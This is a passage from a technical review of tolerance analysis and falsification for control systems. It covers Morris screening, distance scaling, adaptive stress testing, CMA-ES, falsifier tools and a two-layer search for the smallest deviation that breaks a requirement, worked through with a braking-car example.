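The method starts at a random point in the deviation range and changes one parameter at a time by a fixed step until each has changed once. This sequence, called a trajectory, takes k + 1 runs for k parameters, and the analyst repeats it from several starting points. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) applies the method to a simulator of human physiology, using 7 inputs and 20 trajectories for a total of 20 × 8 = 160 runs. Each step in that study covers two-thirds of the input's range.

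Every step yields an elementary effect:

elementary effect = (output after the step − output before it) / size of the step

Two numbers then summarise each parameter's effects. The first, μ*, is the mean of their absolute values and measures the parameter's overall importance. In a plain mean, large positive and negative effects could cancel out. The second, σ, is the standard deviation of the effects. A large σ means the parameter's effect depends on its own value or on the values of other parameters.

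The braking car example can be worked out by hand, using the ranges above, an arrival speed of 11 m/s and four evenly spaced levels for each parameter. A step of two-thirds of the range in brake strength is either between 0.5 and 0.83, which changes the score by 9.68 m, or between 0.67 and 1, which changes it by 6.05 m. Dividing by two-thirds gives effects of 14.5 and 9.1. If both steps occur equally often, μ* is 11.8. The same step in delay is a third of a second and always changes the score by 3.67 m, so its μ* is 5.5 and its σ is zero. Brake strength matters about twice as much as delay over these ranges, and its effect grows as the brakes get weaker.

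da Silva Oliveira, Deantoni and Ferry (2026), in *A Conceptual Framework for Refining Influence Knowledge from Simulation Evidence*, used the method on a simulated robot that finds its way by following signs. One campaign asked what affects the share of camera frames in which the robot detects a sign. It used 16 parameter settings with two runs each, 32 runs in all:

| Parameter | μ* | σ |
|---|---|---|
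| Blob size (a setting of the image processing) | 0.2270 | 0.0055 |
| Ambient lighting | 0.0120 | 0.0230 |
| Wall transparency | 0.0071 | 0.0120 |

Repeated runs at the same setting differed by about 0.0048. Da Silva Oliveira and colleagues' rule was to drop a parameter if the product of its μ* and the step fell below this noise. They dropped wall transparency, whose product was 0.00071, which implies a step of 0.1. With the same step, the product for ambient lighting is 0.0012, also well below the noise, yet they kept it. The rule would justify keeping it only with a step of 0.4 or more.

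In a second campaign, on the robot's average speed, ground friction had a μ* of 0.031, a fifth of the value for the commanded speed, but its σ was 0.057. In follow-up runs, the robot responded more strongly to the commanded speed on a floor with more grip. A parameter with a low μ* and a relatively high σ can still be decisive in combination with another, so an analyst should be slow to drop it.

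Screening results depend on the ranges, as da Silva Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge, and can also depend on the units of the inputs. *Near-Term Emission Targets Need Immediate Attention in the USA* uses scaled effects to deal with the units. For tolerance analysis, the output should be the worst-case score, because a parameter with no effect on the average run may still make the worst run much worse. The treatment of failed runs also matters. The physiology study drops any pair of runs in which either one is flagged. If the flags mark runs in which the simulated system broke down, doing the same in a tolerance analysis would discard the deviations it is meant to find.

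Even the Morris method needs many runs when there are hundreds of parameters. For example, ten trajectories over 350 parameters take 3,510 runs. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* also mentions sequential bifurcation, which changes parameters in groups and keeps splitting the influential groups until single parameters remain.

### "Smallest" depends on the scale

A distance measure has to combine parameters with different units. Zhang and colleagues use a normalised Euclidean distance. They divide each parameter's change by a scale, square the results, add them up and take the square root. The choice of scale can determine which of two deviations is smaller.

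The 2024 paper gives two CarRun deviations, [16.566, 0.409] and [15.136, 0.447], at distances of 0.190 and 0.184 from the nominal point [20, 0.5]. The controller passes at both, and the paper compares them to introduce a search aid based on the similarity of trajectories. The published distances are consistent with dividing each parameter's change by the width of its range, if the widths are about 30 for the turn multiplier and 0.6 for the speed multiplier. This is an inference from solving two equations, one per distance, for the two unknown widths, which yields 30.2 and 0.598. These values are close to round numbers, which makes the explanation plausible, but anyone who needs the exact widths should check the code.

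Other reasonable measures rank the same two points differently:

| Measure | [16.566, 0.409] | [15.136, 0.447] | Nearer point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes divided by range widths of 30 and 0.6 | 0.190 | 0.185 | second |
| Changes divided by nominal values | 0.250 | 0.265 | first |
| Raw changes, no scaling | 3.435 | 4.864 | first |
| Largest single change, divided by range width | 0.152 | 0.162 | first |

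Without scaling, the speed multiplier barely affects the distance, because its range is far narrower than the turn multiplier's. Dividing each deviation by its nominal value is easy to explain ("18 per cent less") but impossible when that value is zero, as it is for the delay of the braking car. Dividing by the width of the range avoids that problem but makes the result depend on the analyst's judgement.

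The braking car shows how much that judgement can affect the tolerance radius. With range widths of 0.5 for brake strength and 0.5 s for delay, the nearest violation is at about 86.5 per cent brake strength and a delay of 0.09 s, and the radius is 0.33. Widening the delay range to 1 s moves the nearest violation to 94 per cent brake strength and a delay of 0.19 s and reduces the radius to 0.23, even though the car, its controller and the set of unsafe deviations are unchanged. A radius therefore means little without its range widths, and two controllers can be compared only using the same widths. Publishing the raw parameter values of each violation lets readers apply their own scale.

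Zhang and colleagues concede in their 2023 paper that the distance may be large even though the system behaves much as before, for example if the mass of the cart and the force of the push in Cart-Pole change together. Ignoring the pole, a 2 kg cart pushed with 20 newtons accelerates like a 1 kg cart pushed with 10. No choice of widths fixes this. They suggest measuring instead how far apart the resulting system dynamics are, for example with the Wasserstein distance, which compares probability distributions.

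### Are nearer deviations likelier?

The argument for seeking the nearest violation depends largely on small deviations being more common than large ones. This is generally true for a single parameter that scatters around its nominal value, but false for one that drifts. If brakes leave the factory at full strength and spend most of their lives near 85 per cent, 85 per cent is more likely than 99. It is also false under the uniform distributions that analysts often assume when they lack data, because these make every value in the range equally likely.

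With several parameters, unequal uncertainty alone can make a nearer deviation less likely than a farther one. Suppose the braking car's strength varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and its delay follows the upper half of a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02 s. The violation that was nearest with equal range widths, 86.5 per cent strength and a 0.09 s delay, needs a delay 4.6 standard deviations from zero. Braking at 80.7 per cent strength with no delay also reaches the limit, but needs a change of only 1.9 standard deviations in one parameter. Measured in range widths, this second deviation is farther away (0.39 against 0.33), but it is about 15,000 times more likely.

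Correlation between parameters also makes the ordinary distance a poor guide to how likely a deviation is. A leak in a brake line, for example, can both weaken the brakes and delay their response. If two parameters have a correlation of 0.9, a deviation of one standard deviation in each is about 13,000 times more likely when both move in the same direction than when they move in opposite directions, yet the ordinary distance is the same in both cases.

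In structural reliability analysis, the failure nearest to the origin is also the most probable failure point if the parameters are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability density then depends only on the distance from the origin and falls as that distance grows. *Limit-behavior of a hybrid evolutionary algorithm for the Hasofer-Lind reliability index problem* (2023) sets out this condition, which goes back to work by Hasofer and Lind in 1974. The distance to the nearest failure, in standard deviations, is called the reliability index β. Real parameters rarely come in this form, so engineers must first transform them, as *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) explains. For independent normal parameters, they subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, but correlated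 or skewed parameters need a more elaborate transformation.

The index also gives a rough probability of failure by treating the boundary between safe and unsafe as flat near that point. In a worked example in *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025), a β of 2.74 gives a failure probability of 0.00307, compared with 0.00287 from ten million random samples. According to the paper, the approximation gets worse when the boundary curves strongly or when there are several such points. Both can happen with a learned controller, whose tolerance set can have any shape.

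When the spreads are known, then, standard deviations are a better scale than range widths, with a correction for correlation.

### Seeking the most probable failure

One can also maximise probability instead of using a distance. Sitorus and colleagues define most-likely failure analysis as finding the parameter value p and input i with the highest probability Pr(p, i) among those that violate the requirement. The input may change over time, so the analysis covers faults that come and go during a run.

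Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a well-known way of doing this. It trains a second reinforcement learning agent, an adversary, to choose a disturbance at each time step, such as an error in a sensor reading. The goal is to find the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure, where a sequence's likelihood is the product of its step probabilities. At each step, the adversary's reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so less likely disturbances earn less. A run that ends in failure earns a further reward of zero or more. A run that ends safely receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, a measure of how close it came to failing, so near-failures receive smaller penalties.

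The method needs more information than a distance measure does. The simulator has to report the likelihood of each step, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance. Above all, someone has to supply the probability density of the disturbances, from expert knowledge or data, and the result is sensitive to that density. For example, about 2.7 per cent of cars have brakes too weak to stop from 11 m/s if the standard deviation of brake strength is 0.1, but only about 1 in 18,000 do if it is 0.05.

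Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, faced this problem when they tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their test scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead, and noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Measuring real sensor noise is expensive, so they took a noise model from a safety specification, with a standard deviation along the road of 1 m plus 2 per cent of the distance. They argue that any sensor that meets the specification will do at least as well. This is reasonable for a safety limit, but the most likely failure under the specification may not be the most likely one with the truck's actual sensor.

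Ordinary random sampling from the noise model produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, while the trained AST adversary caused one in about 95 per cent of 300 runs. A rival method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise found so far, caused collisions in only 3 per cent. But its failures were much more probable than AST's, with an average log-probability of −1,491 against −2,870, even though AST is designed to find likely failures. Nearly all of AST's failures also followed one pattern, which included a rightward error that wasn't necessary to cause the collision.

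The balance of the reward is probably part of the reason. In preliminary tests, Warner and colleagues raised the fixed penalty for ending without a collision from 1,000 to 10,000. The share of runs with a collision rose from 72 to 96 per cent, while the average log-probability fell from −2,124 to −5,360. A larger penalty gives the adversary more incentive to cause a crash and relatively less to keep it plausible.

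AST also handles slow or constant deviations poorly. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which presents a method for testing robot controllers before deployment, notes that AST works on sequences over time and not on static parameter settings. If the noise model draws each step's error independently, 100 consecutive readings that are each one standard deviation too high have a log-probability 50 lower than 100 perfect readings, which makes them more than 10²¹ times less likely. But a badly calibrated sensor makes this error on every trip. To represent such a sensor, the noise model has to include a constant offset with its own probability, or let each error depend on the one before.

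Data can supply a more realistic density. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods for automated driving, describes a method that learns the distribution of traffic scenarios from real-world records and then generates increasingly rare and dangerous ones. Practitioners consulted for the review already used similar techniques and said the main limitation was the large number of dimensions.

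## Finding the worst run under one fixed deviation

A controller tolerates a deviation only if its worst-case score Γ is at least zero. There are usually infinitely many possible runs under one deviation, so the analyst has to search for the worst one. This lower search holds δ fixed and varies the starting states, input signals and disturbances. The upper search then uses the result to choose the next δ. Zhang and colleagues (2023) treat the lower search as a replaceable component that can use any falsification tool.

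### Falsification as optimisation

Because the robustness value ρ is a number, looking for a violation becomes the minimisation problem of finding the permitted starting state and input signal whose run has the lowest ρ.

An input signal has a value at every instant, too many to search. Most tools therefore choose values at a few control points and interpolate between them. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* uses a standard benchmark, a simulated car with an automatic transmission. Seven throttle values and three brake values describe a 50-second drive, so the search has ten dimensions. The requirement is that speed stays at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a peak speed of 119.6 in that window and a score of about 0.4. Full throttle throughout gives a score of −0.2, which is a violation.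 The control points also limit what the search can find. With only three brake values over 50 seconds, the search cannot test a one-second press of the brake.

A controller that steers by camera needs a different set-up because the images depend on where the car goes, so a tester can't choose them freely. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) instead varies the environment, for example the obstacles around the car, and lets the simulator produce the images.

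A black box provides no gradients, and the minimum and maximum operations in the score create kinks and many local low points. Elimelech and colleagues sort the usual search methods into two groups. Active methods, mainly Bayesian optimisation, build a statistical model of how the score depends on the input and use it to pick the next run. Passive methods, such as simulated annealing, sample without such a model. Simulated annealing changes the current input at random and sometimes accepts a worse result to escape a local low point. Adaptive stress testing can also serve as a lower search, though its reward favours likely disturbances as well as low scores.

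### CMA-ES step by step

For their lower search, Zhang and colleagues mainly used CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). A search over two variables in the braking car example shows how it works. Suppose the brakes are at 80 per cent strength with no delay, and the sealed unit may detect the 15 m mark up to 1.5 m early or late. The score is then ρ = 15 − e − v²/8, where e is how many metres late the unit detects the mark.

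1. **Sample.** CMA-ES draws candidates from a normal distribution, a cloud of points around a centre. Six is the usual number for two variables. Here the cloud starts at v = 10 m/s and e = 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each.
2. **Rank.** The simulator runs each candidate, and the algorithm sorts them by score, lowest first. A made-up draw might look like this:

| Speed (m/s) | Lateness (m) | ρ | Rank |
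|---|---|---|---|
| 10.6 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 10.1 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 10.3 | −0.4 | 2.14 | 3 |
| 9.7 | 0.1 | 3.14 | 4 |
| 9.8 | −0.6 | 3.60 | 5 |
| 9.4 | 0.3 | 3.66 | 6 |

3. **Move the mean.** The new centre is a weighted average of the best half. The standard weights for three candidates are about 0.64, 0.28 and 0.08, which puts the centre at 10.44 m/s and 0.24 m. The score there is 1.15, down from 2.5 at the old centre.
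4. **Reshape the spread.** The covariance matrix stores the cloud's width in each direction and its tilt. All three of the best candidates were faster than the old centre, but one of them braked early. CMA-ES blends this pattern into the matrix, so the cloud becomes narrower in lateness than in speed and tilts towards runs that are both fast and late. A separate step size scales the whole cloud. It grows while the centre keeps moving the same way and shrinks when successive moves cancel out.

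The algorithm repeats these steps until the score stops falling or the budget runs out. It also needs a rule for candidates outside the permitted range, such as moving them back to the edge. The worst run in this example lies in a corner, at 11 m/s and 1.5 m late, and scores −1.6.

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten would not change the search. It is mostly a local method and can converge to a local minimum that is not the worst run, so analysts often restart it from several points.

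### Going on after the first violation

An engineer who only wants one failure to debug can stop as soon as a score falls below zero. The lower search often can't stop there, because its score has to guide the upper search.

The true worst-case scores are −1.6 at 80 per cent brake strength and −3.8 at 70 per cent, so the weaker brakes are more dangerous. Suppose, however, that the search above stops at its first violation. At 80 per cent, this is a run at 10.9 m/s and 0.3 m late, with a score of −0.15. At 70 per cent, it might be a run at 10.2 m/s and 0.2 m late, with a score of −0.06. An upper search that compares deviations by these scores would treat the stronger brakes as more dangerous and search in the wrong direction.

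Stopping early is fine if the upper search only asks whether a deviation causes a violation. It saves runs, too.

### How a weak search overstates tolerance

The lower search tries only possible runs, so the lowest score it finds is never below Γ. It may be above Γ if the search missed the worst run. Any error therefore makes the controller look more tolerant than it is.

For the braking car without sensor error, the worst run is the one with the highest arrival speed. The car stops in time if its brake strength g is at least v²/150, or, with perfect brakes, if the delay is at most (15 − v²/10)/v seconds. A search that never gets to 11 m/s would report these limits:

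| Fastest speed tried (m/s) | Loss of brake strength apparently tolerated | Delay apparently tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | 33.3% | 0.50 s |
| 10.5 | 26.5% | 0.38 s |
| 10.8 | 22.2% | 0.31 s |
| 11.0 (true worst case) | 19.3% | 0.26 s |

An analyst who tests only the average speed would overstate the tolerable delay by almost a factor of two. Testing ten random speeds would reduce the overstatement to about a sixth, because the fastest of the ten is 10.8 m/s on average.

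Random sampling gets much worse at finding violations as the number of dimensions grows. If a violation needs ten inputs to lie in the top tenth of their ranges, only one random sample in ten billion will cause it. In the comparison in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, uniform random sampling found no violation of the transmission car's speed limit in any of ten attempts, even though keeping the throttle fully open would have caused one.

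### When robustness values mislead

The search also depends on the score falling as runs get closer to a violation. Ernst and Fejlek (2024), in *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, show that this can fail badly on the same car transmission model. They require that at every moment during the first 29 seconds, the engine is either below 4,770 rpm or stays above 1,000 rpm for the next second. They started CMA-ES from 50 random inputs, and 12 of the searches had found a violation after 2,500 simulations.

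They then added a second clause to the requirement with "and". The new clause requires the car either to stay below a speed of 100 for the first 29 seconds or to stay above 64 in the last second. An input that violates either clause violates the whole requirement, so every input that violated the old requirement still violates the new one. Yet the number of successful searches fell from 12 to 0.

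The likely cause is the scale problem from mixed units. A run with 300 rpm to spare on the first clause and 20 units of speed on the second scores 20. A run with only 50 rpm to spare and the same speed margin also scores 20, so CMA-ES ranks the two runs equally, although the second is much closer to a violation.

Discrete outputs cause a different problem. The car's gear is always 1, 2, 3 or 4, so small changes to the input often don't change a score based on gear. Ernst and Fejlek report that CMA-ES almost always stopped at once on such a requirement, because neighbouring samples all had the same score.

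Their remedy is to search without using the score. The algorithm keeps a library of past runs and, at each step, picks a random target, such as a certain speed at a certain time. It takes the stored run that came nearest to the target, randomly alters that run's input, and adds the new run to the library. A run in a region with few other runs is nearest to many targets, so the algorithm picks it often and reaches new behaviour. In ten attempts per requirement, the algorithm found a violation six times for the engine-speed requirement and nine times for one that combines speed and gear.

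On the transmission car, the method succeeded in 385 of 400 attempts, ten for each of 40 requirements. Uniform random sampling succeeded in 237, and a random sampler that favours extreme input values succeeded in 359. On a second benchmark, with five cars in a row, the sampler that favours extreme values did slightly better than the method, with 179 successes out of 180 against 175. Extreme inputs take little compute to try and are often the worst, as with the braking car, so any lower search should include them.

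Exploration can show that a violation exists, but it does not search for the lowest score, which is a drawback for tolerance analysis. Ernst and Fejlek suggest using its runs as starting points for an optimiser. This would suit an upper search that needs Γ.

### Which falsifier to use

Breach, from 2010, and S-TaLiRo, from 2011, are the older toolboxes, and many later tools build on them or are compared with them. Zhang and colleagues connected Breach to their 2023 framework. PSY-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, won a prize in 2022 at ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools. The competition's falsification category allows each tool ten attempts per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. It counts the successful attempts and averages the number of simulations they took.

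FReaK was the leading tool by 2025, and was the best entrant on 20 of 21 requirements in the competition results that *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* reproduces. It learns a linear model of the system from its runs, computes the worst input for that model, and tries this input on the real simulator. It needed an average of 4.8 simulations to find a violation of the transmission car's speed limit.

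Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) follow a similar plan with nonlinear models in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*. They train a neural network to predict how the system's state changes, convert it into an explicit formula, and use that to compute an input that should violate the requirement. If the real system still meets the requirement, they add that run to the training data. They report needing orders of magnitude fewer experiments than optimisers that don't model the system's dynamics.

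#### Language models

The newest method, LLM-Falsifier (September 2026), replaces the optimiser with a language model. The prompt contains the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the ten most recent runs, each with its score, some output values and the moment that determined the score. The model proposes one input, the simulator runs it, and the result goes into the next prompt.

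With OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, this method ranked first on 14 of the 21 requirements, including two ties, although its budget was 100 simulations instead of 1,500. On six requirements it found a violation with its first simulation in all ten attempts. A numerical optimiser has no earlier results to guide it at that point, but a language model can infer from the word "throttle" that opening it makes a car go faster. A test with a smaller model supports this explanation. Given only numbered inputs and scores, the model needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed limit and failed once in ten attempts. With the names and the requirement in the prompt, it needed 1.4 and never failed. The benchmarks have been public for years, so they may also have been in the models' training data.

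The method found no violation of four requirements. Two of them concern gears, where the score again plateaus. The method also takes about 82 seconds per proposal on the transmission car. In a tolerance analysis that tries 100 deviations with ten proposals each, the model alone would take almost 23 hours, which is worthwhile only if each simulation also takes a long time.

All these rankings measure how quickly a tool finds any violation, after which it stops. They don't show which tool gets closest to Γ.

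#### Proxy programs for AI controllers

Sometimes the controller takes up most of the computing time. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that running the neural network took 79 per cent of PSY-TaLiRo's time in one self-driving task. The paper's tool, Synthify, replaces the network with a simple formula that imitates it. For this task, the formula sets the steering command to 0.207 times the heading angle, minus 0.313 times the distance from the centre line, minus 0.272. Synthify then uses simulated annealing to search for violations with the formula in control. It reruns each violation with the real network and adjusts the formula if the violation does not recur.

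Synthify also splits a requirement with several clauses into its parts and searches for a violation of one part at a time, which avoids the masking that caused CMA-ES to fail. In tests on eight systems, all of its search trials found a violation, compared with 54.5 per cent of PSY-TaLiRo's. On the five systems where PSY-TaLiRo found any violations, Synthify took an average of 2.6 seconds per violation, compared with 33.2 seconds for PSY-TaLiRo. Shi and colleagues excluded seven other systems because their controllers had no known failures, so the success rates apply to controllers with known faults.

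Rerunning removes false alarms but can't reveal violations the formula missed. This matters more under a deviation, because weak brakes or a heavy load can take the car into states where nobody has compared the formula with the network. The safe course is to refit the formula for each δ, or at least to use the real controller to rerun some cases the formula passed.

#### Mixing cheap and costly simulators

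Another way to save time is to run most candidates in a fast, simplified simulator. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024) uses Bayesian optimisation to choose both the next input and the simulator to run it in. Its statistical model treats the accurate simulator's score as a multiple of the fast simulator's score plus a correction, which it learns from runs in both. Each step picks the run expected to give the most information about the worst input per unit of computing time.

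On five simulated tasks, this reduced the computation needed to find each confirmed violation by between 2.7 and 70 per cent, compared with the same kind of search using only the accurate simulator. But for the same number of runs, searching only in the accurate simulator found more violations on four of the five tasks.

Some of these faster simulators would be unsuitable for tolerance analysis. In the pole-balancing task, the faster version pushes the cart with half the force, and in the moon-landing task it leaves out the wind. Force and wind are among the deviations that Zhang and colleagues study, so a run in the faster version would test a different δ. A faster simulator should save time on something else, such as graphics or time steps.

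*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, November 2026) describes a simpler scheme. It runs a sample of driving scenarios in both simulators and trains a classifier to predict whether the two will agree on pass or fail. During the search, it uses the faster simulator only when the classifier confidently predicts agreement, and the slower one otherwise. This caution is justified because a false pass in the faster simulator hides a real failure, while a false alarm wastes time.

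Across three driving scenarios, the scheme found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in the compute-intensive simulator as a search that used only that simulator, and it needed 31 per cent fewer runs there. Choosing the simulator at random did not give the same benefit. For a lower search, agreement on the verdict is not quite enough, because two simulators can both produce a collision and still give different values of Γ. Sorokin and colleagues also train the classifier on one version of the vehicle, so it would need training on runs under many deviations before an analyst could trust it across all of them.

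### When the same input gives different runs

In many realistic simulators, unlike the cases discussed so far, the same input can produce different scores. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation in CARLA between runs with the same starting conditions and events. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a later study in which a third of the CARLA driving scenarios were potentially flaky, meaning their results can change between runs.

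Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, list the causes of variation between runs. Parallel threads finish in a different order each time, messages between programs arrive late, and a neural network takes a little longer on one frame than on the next. The order in which numbers are added can also change the result, because computers round after each step. These small differences build up during the run.

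To detect the problem, an analyst can run one input about 20 times and compare the traces. The 2021 study of game engines calculates how far each vehicle's path varies between repeats and takes the largest value over all vehicles and instants. If positions vary by 0.3 m, a score of 0.1 m is weak evidence of whether the run is safe.

Variation of this kind can mislead a search because the search picks out the lowest scores. Suppose a deviation's true worst score is 0.5 m and the simulator adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. Among 100 runs near the worst input, the lowest score will be about −0.25 m on average, which looks like a violation but is due entirely to simulator error.

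Fixing the random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator, makes all deliberate randomness repeat exactly. It also makes comparisons between two deviations fairer by testing both under the same noise. It does not affect thread timing or message delays. A single seed produces only one sequence of disturbances, but Γ covers every possible sequence, so the lower search should try many seeds and record the seed of each violation.

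For the rest, the analyst reruns the worst input and reports how often it fails. A few repeats may not be enough. A failure that occurs in one run out of 20 has a 77 per cent chance of not appearing in five repeats, and it takes 59 repeats to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. The analyst can save simulation runs by running most candidates once and repeating only those with scores near or below zero.

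If the variation between runs represents something real, such as sensor noise or a controller's random choices, one rare failure is enough to break strict satisfaction, but variation from thread timing on the analyst's computer is a fault of the simulator. Valle and colleagues tested one system of each kind, a lift dispatcher that uses a randomised algorithm and a small robot in a simulator that doesn't repeat exactly. They shortened failing tests step by step, using repeated runs to check that the same failure remained. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because they left less time for unrelated variation to build up.

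Analysts can also check failures with a second simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs each test in two simulators and steers the search towards failures that occur in both, since these are less likely to be caused by a flaw in one simulator. This method can discard a real failure that only the more realistic simulator reproduces, so analysts should inspect these cases instead of counting them as passes.

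## Searching for the smallest deviation that breaks the requirement

The lower search gives a worst-case score Γ for one deviation at a time. The upper search has to find the deviation nearest to the nominal point whose Γ is negative. Zhang and colleagues call this minimum tolerance falsification and write it as a constrained problem:

minimise ‖δ − δ0‖ over the deviation range, subject to Γ(δ) < 0

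The bars stand for the normalised distance. For the braking car, suppose only the brakes can weaken, and let x be the loss of brake strength divided by its range width of 0.5. Then x = 0 means perfect brakes and x = 1 means half strength. The worst run arrives at 11 m/s, so

Γ = 15 − 12.1/(1 − 0.5x)

The score reaches zero at x ≈ 0.387, or about 80.67 per cent brake strength. A score of zero counts as a pass, so there is no smallest deviation that violates the requirement, because another always lies closer to that point. In practice, the analyst stops when the remaining gap is too small to matter.

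Finding any violation is easier than finding the one with the smallest deviation. Γ is already a minimum over runs, so the search can minimise over deviations and runs together, and an ordinary falsifier can treat brake strength and delay as two more inputs. For the braking car, the lowest score is −14.7 m, which occurs with half-strength brakes, a delay of half a second and an arrival speed of 11 m/s. This violates the requirement but doesn't show how much wear the car can tolerate. Finding the smallest deviation means keeping both Γ and the distance from the nominal point low, and these goals conflict because moving closer to that point usually raises Γ.

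With a single parameter, repeated halving is enough to locate the boundary. The braking car fails at x = 0.5, passes at 0.25 and 0.375, and fails at 0.4375, so four lower searches place the boundary between 0.375 and 0.4375. This method assumes that everything beyond the first violation also fails, but the fog example of Ghalan and colleagues suggests that this needn't be true. With two or more parameters, there are also infinitely many directions to try.

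### Why adding the distance to the score fails

Falsifiers such as Breach and PSY-TaLiRo let users replace the score that they minimise. The obvious replacement is Γ + λ × distance, where the weight λ sets how much distance counts. It doesn't work for the braking car:

| x | Γ | Γ + x | Γ + 12.1x | Γ + 20x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nominal) | 2.90 | 2.90 | **2.90** | **2.90** |
| 0.387 (boundary) | 0.00 | 0.39 | 4.68 | 7.73 |
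| 0.4 | −0.13 | 0.28 | 4.72 | 7.88 |
| 0.7 | −3.62 | −2.92 | 4.85 | 10.38 |
| 1 (half strength) | −9.20 | **−8.20** | **2.90** | 10.80 |

The best score in each column, which is the lowest, is in bold. When the weight is below 12.1, the best score is at half-strength brakes, the violation in the range farthest from the nominal point. Above 12.1, it is at the nominal point itself, which isn't a violation. At exactly 12.1, the two points tie.

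No other weight can help, because Γ is concave in x, meaning that between any two of its points the curve lies above the straight line joining them. Adding the linear term λx keeps the curve concave, and the lowest point of a concave curve over an interval is always at one of the ends.

Delay gives much the same result. If y is the delay divided by 0.5 s, then Γ = 2.9 − 5.5y, a straight line. The sum is therefore lowest at one end of the range, unless λ is exactly 5.5, which makes the sum the same for every delay. If Γ curved the other way, some value of λ would put the minimum on the boundary, but that value depends on how steeply Γ falls there, so the analyst would have to locate the boundary before choosing λ.

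A search with the summed score can still test deviations near the boundary before settling on the wrong answer, so an analyst who records every violation may get a useful one. A second problem is that a search that chooses the deviation and the starting conditions together can make a harmful deviation look safe. Brakes at 75 per cent look safe if the search happens to pair them with a car arriving at 9 m/s, which stops with 4.2 m to spare, but a car arriving at 11 m/s with the same brakes overshoots by 1.1 m.

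### Scores that respect the constraint

Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation*, a blog post on testing autonomous systems, discusses the same difficulty in searching for the most likely failure. Ideally, according to the post, the score measures closeness to failure while the run is safe and becomes the negative of the run's probability once it fails. The search then looks first for any failure and afterward for more likely ones.

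The same method works for distance. A deviation that passes scores Γ, and one that fails scores its distance minus the largest distance possible in the range. Every violation therefore scores below every pass, and the nearest violation scores lowest. With x as the only parameter, the largest distance is 1, so the score drops from 0 at the boundary to its minimum of about −0.61 just past it, then climbs back to 0 at x = 1.

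The post adds that subtracting a weighted probability from the score "may be easier to optimize" in practice. This is plausible for methods that fit a smooth model to the score, such as Bayesian optimisation, because a sudden jump is hard to fit. The jump isn't a problem for CMA-ES, which uses only the ranking of the candidates.

A multi-objective algorithm needs no weight. It keeps every deviation unless another candidate is both nearer and lower in Γ. For brake strength alone, every value of x qualifies, including those just past the boundary, and the analyst picks the nearest one with a negative Γ. Zhang and colleagues built one such algorithm, NSGA-II, into their framework, along with random sampling and an ant-colony method. They mainly used CMA-ES because it did better than the other evolutionary methods in preliminary experiments.

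### The two-layer algorithm, line by line

The 13-line algorithm of Zhang and colleagues takes five inputs: the system, the controller, the STL requirement, the deviation range, and an objective function f that scores deviations.

- **Line 1** sets the best deviation found so far to "none".
- **Line 2** picks an initial batch of deviations from the range.
- **Line 3** starts the upper loop, which runs until the budget is spent or another stopping rule applies.
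- **Line 4** empties the list of objective values.
- **Line 5** starts the inner loop over the deviations in the batch.
- **Line 6** builds the deviated system, for example by setting the simulator's brake strength to 0.8 and its delay to 0.3 s.
- **Line 7** runs the lower search on that system. It returns γ, the lowest robustness value found, which serves as the estimate of Γ.
- **Line 8** computes the objective value v = f(δ, γ).
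- **Line 9** adds v to the list, and line 10 ends the inner loop.
- **Line 11** updates the best deviation.
- **Line 12** uses the objective values to choose the next batch, and line 13 ends the upper loop.

The important choice is f. The paper describes it only in words, as a measure of whether a deviation causes a violation and lies close to the nominal point. The two-part score is one way to fill this in. Here is a made-up first batch for the braking car, with both parameters free to change and the lower search assumed to find the true worst run:

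| Brake strength | Delay (s) | Γ (m) | Distance | Γ + distance | Two-part score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.30 | −1.04 | 0.61 | −0.43 | −0.81 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | −3.39 | 0.63 | −2.75 | −0.78 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | −3.43 | 0.72 | −2.70 | −0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | −9.57 | 1.13 | −8.44 | −0.28 |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

The largest possible distance here is √2 (about 1.41), when both parameters are at their limits. The two-part score ranks the nearest violation first, while the summed score ranks it last of the four and ranks the farthest violation first.

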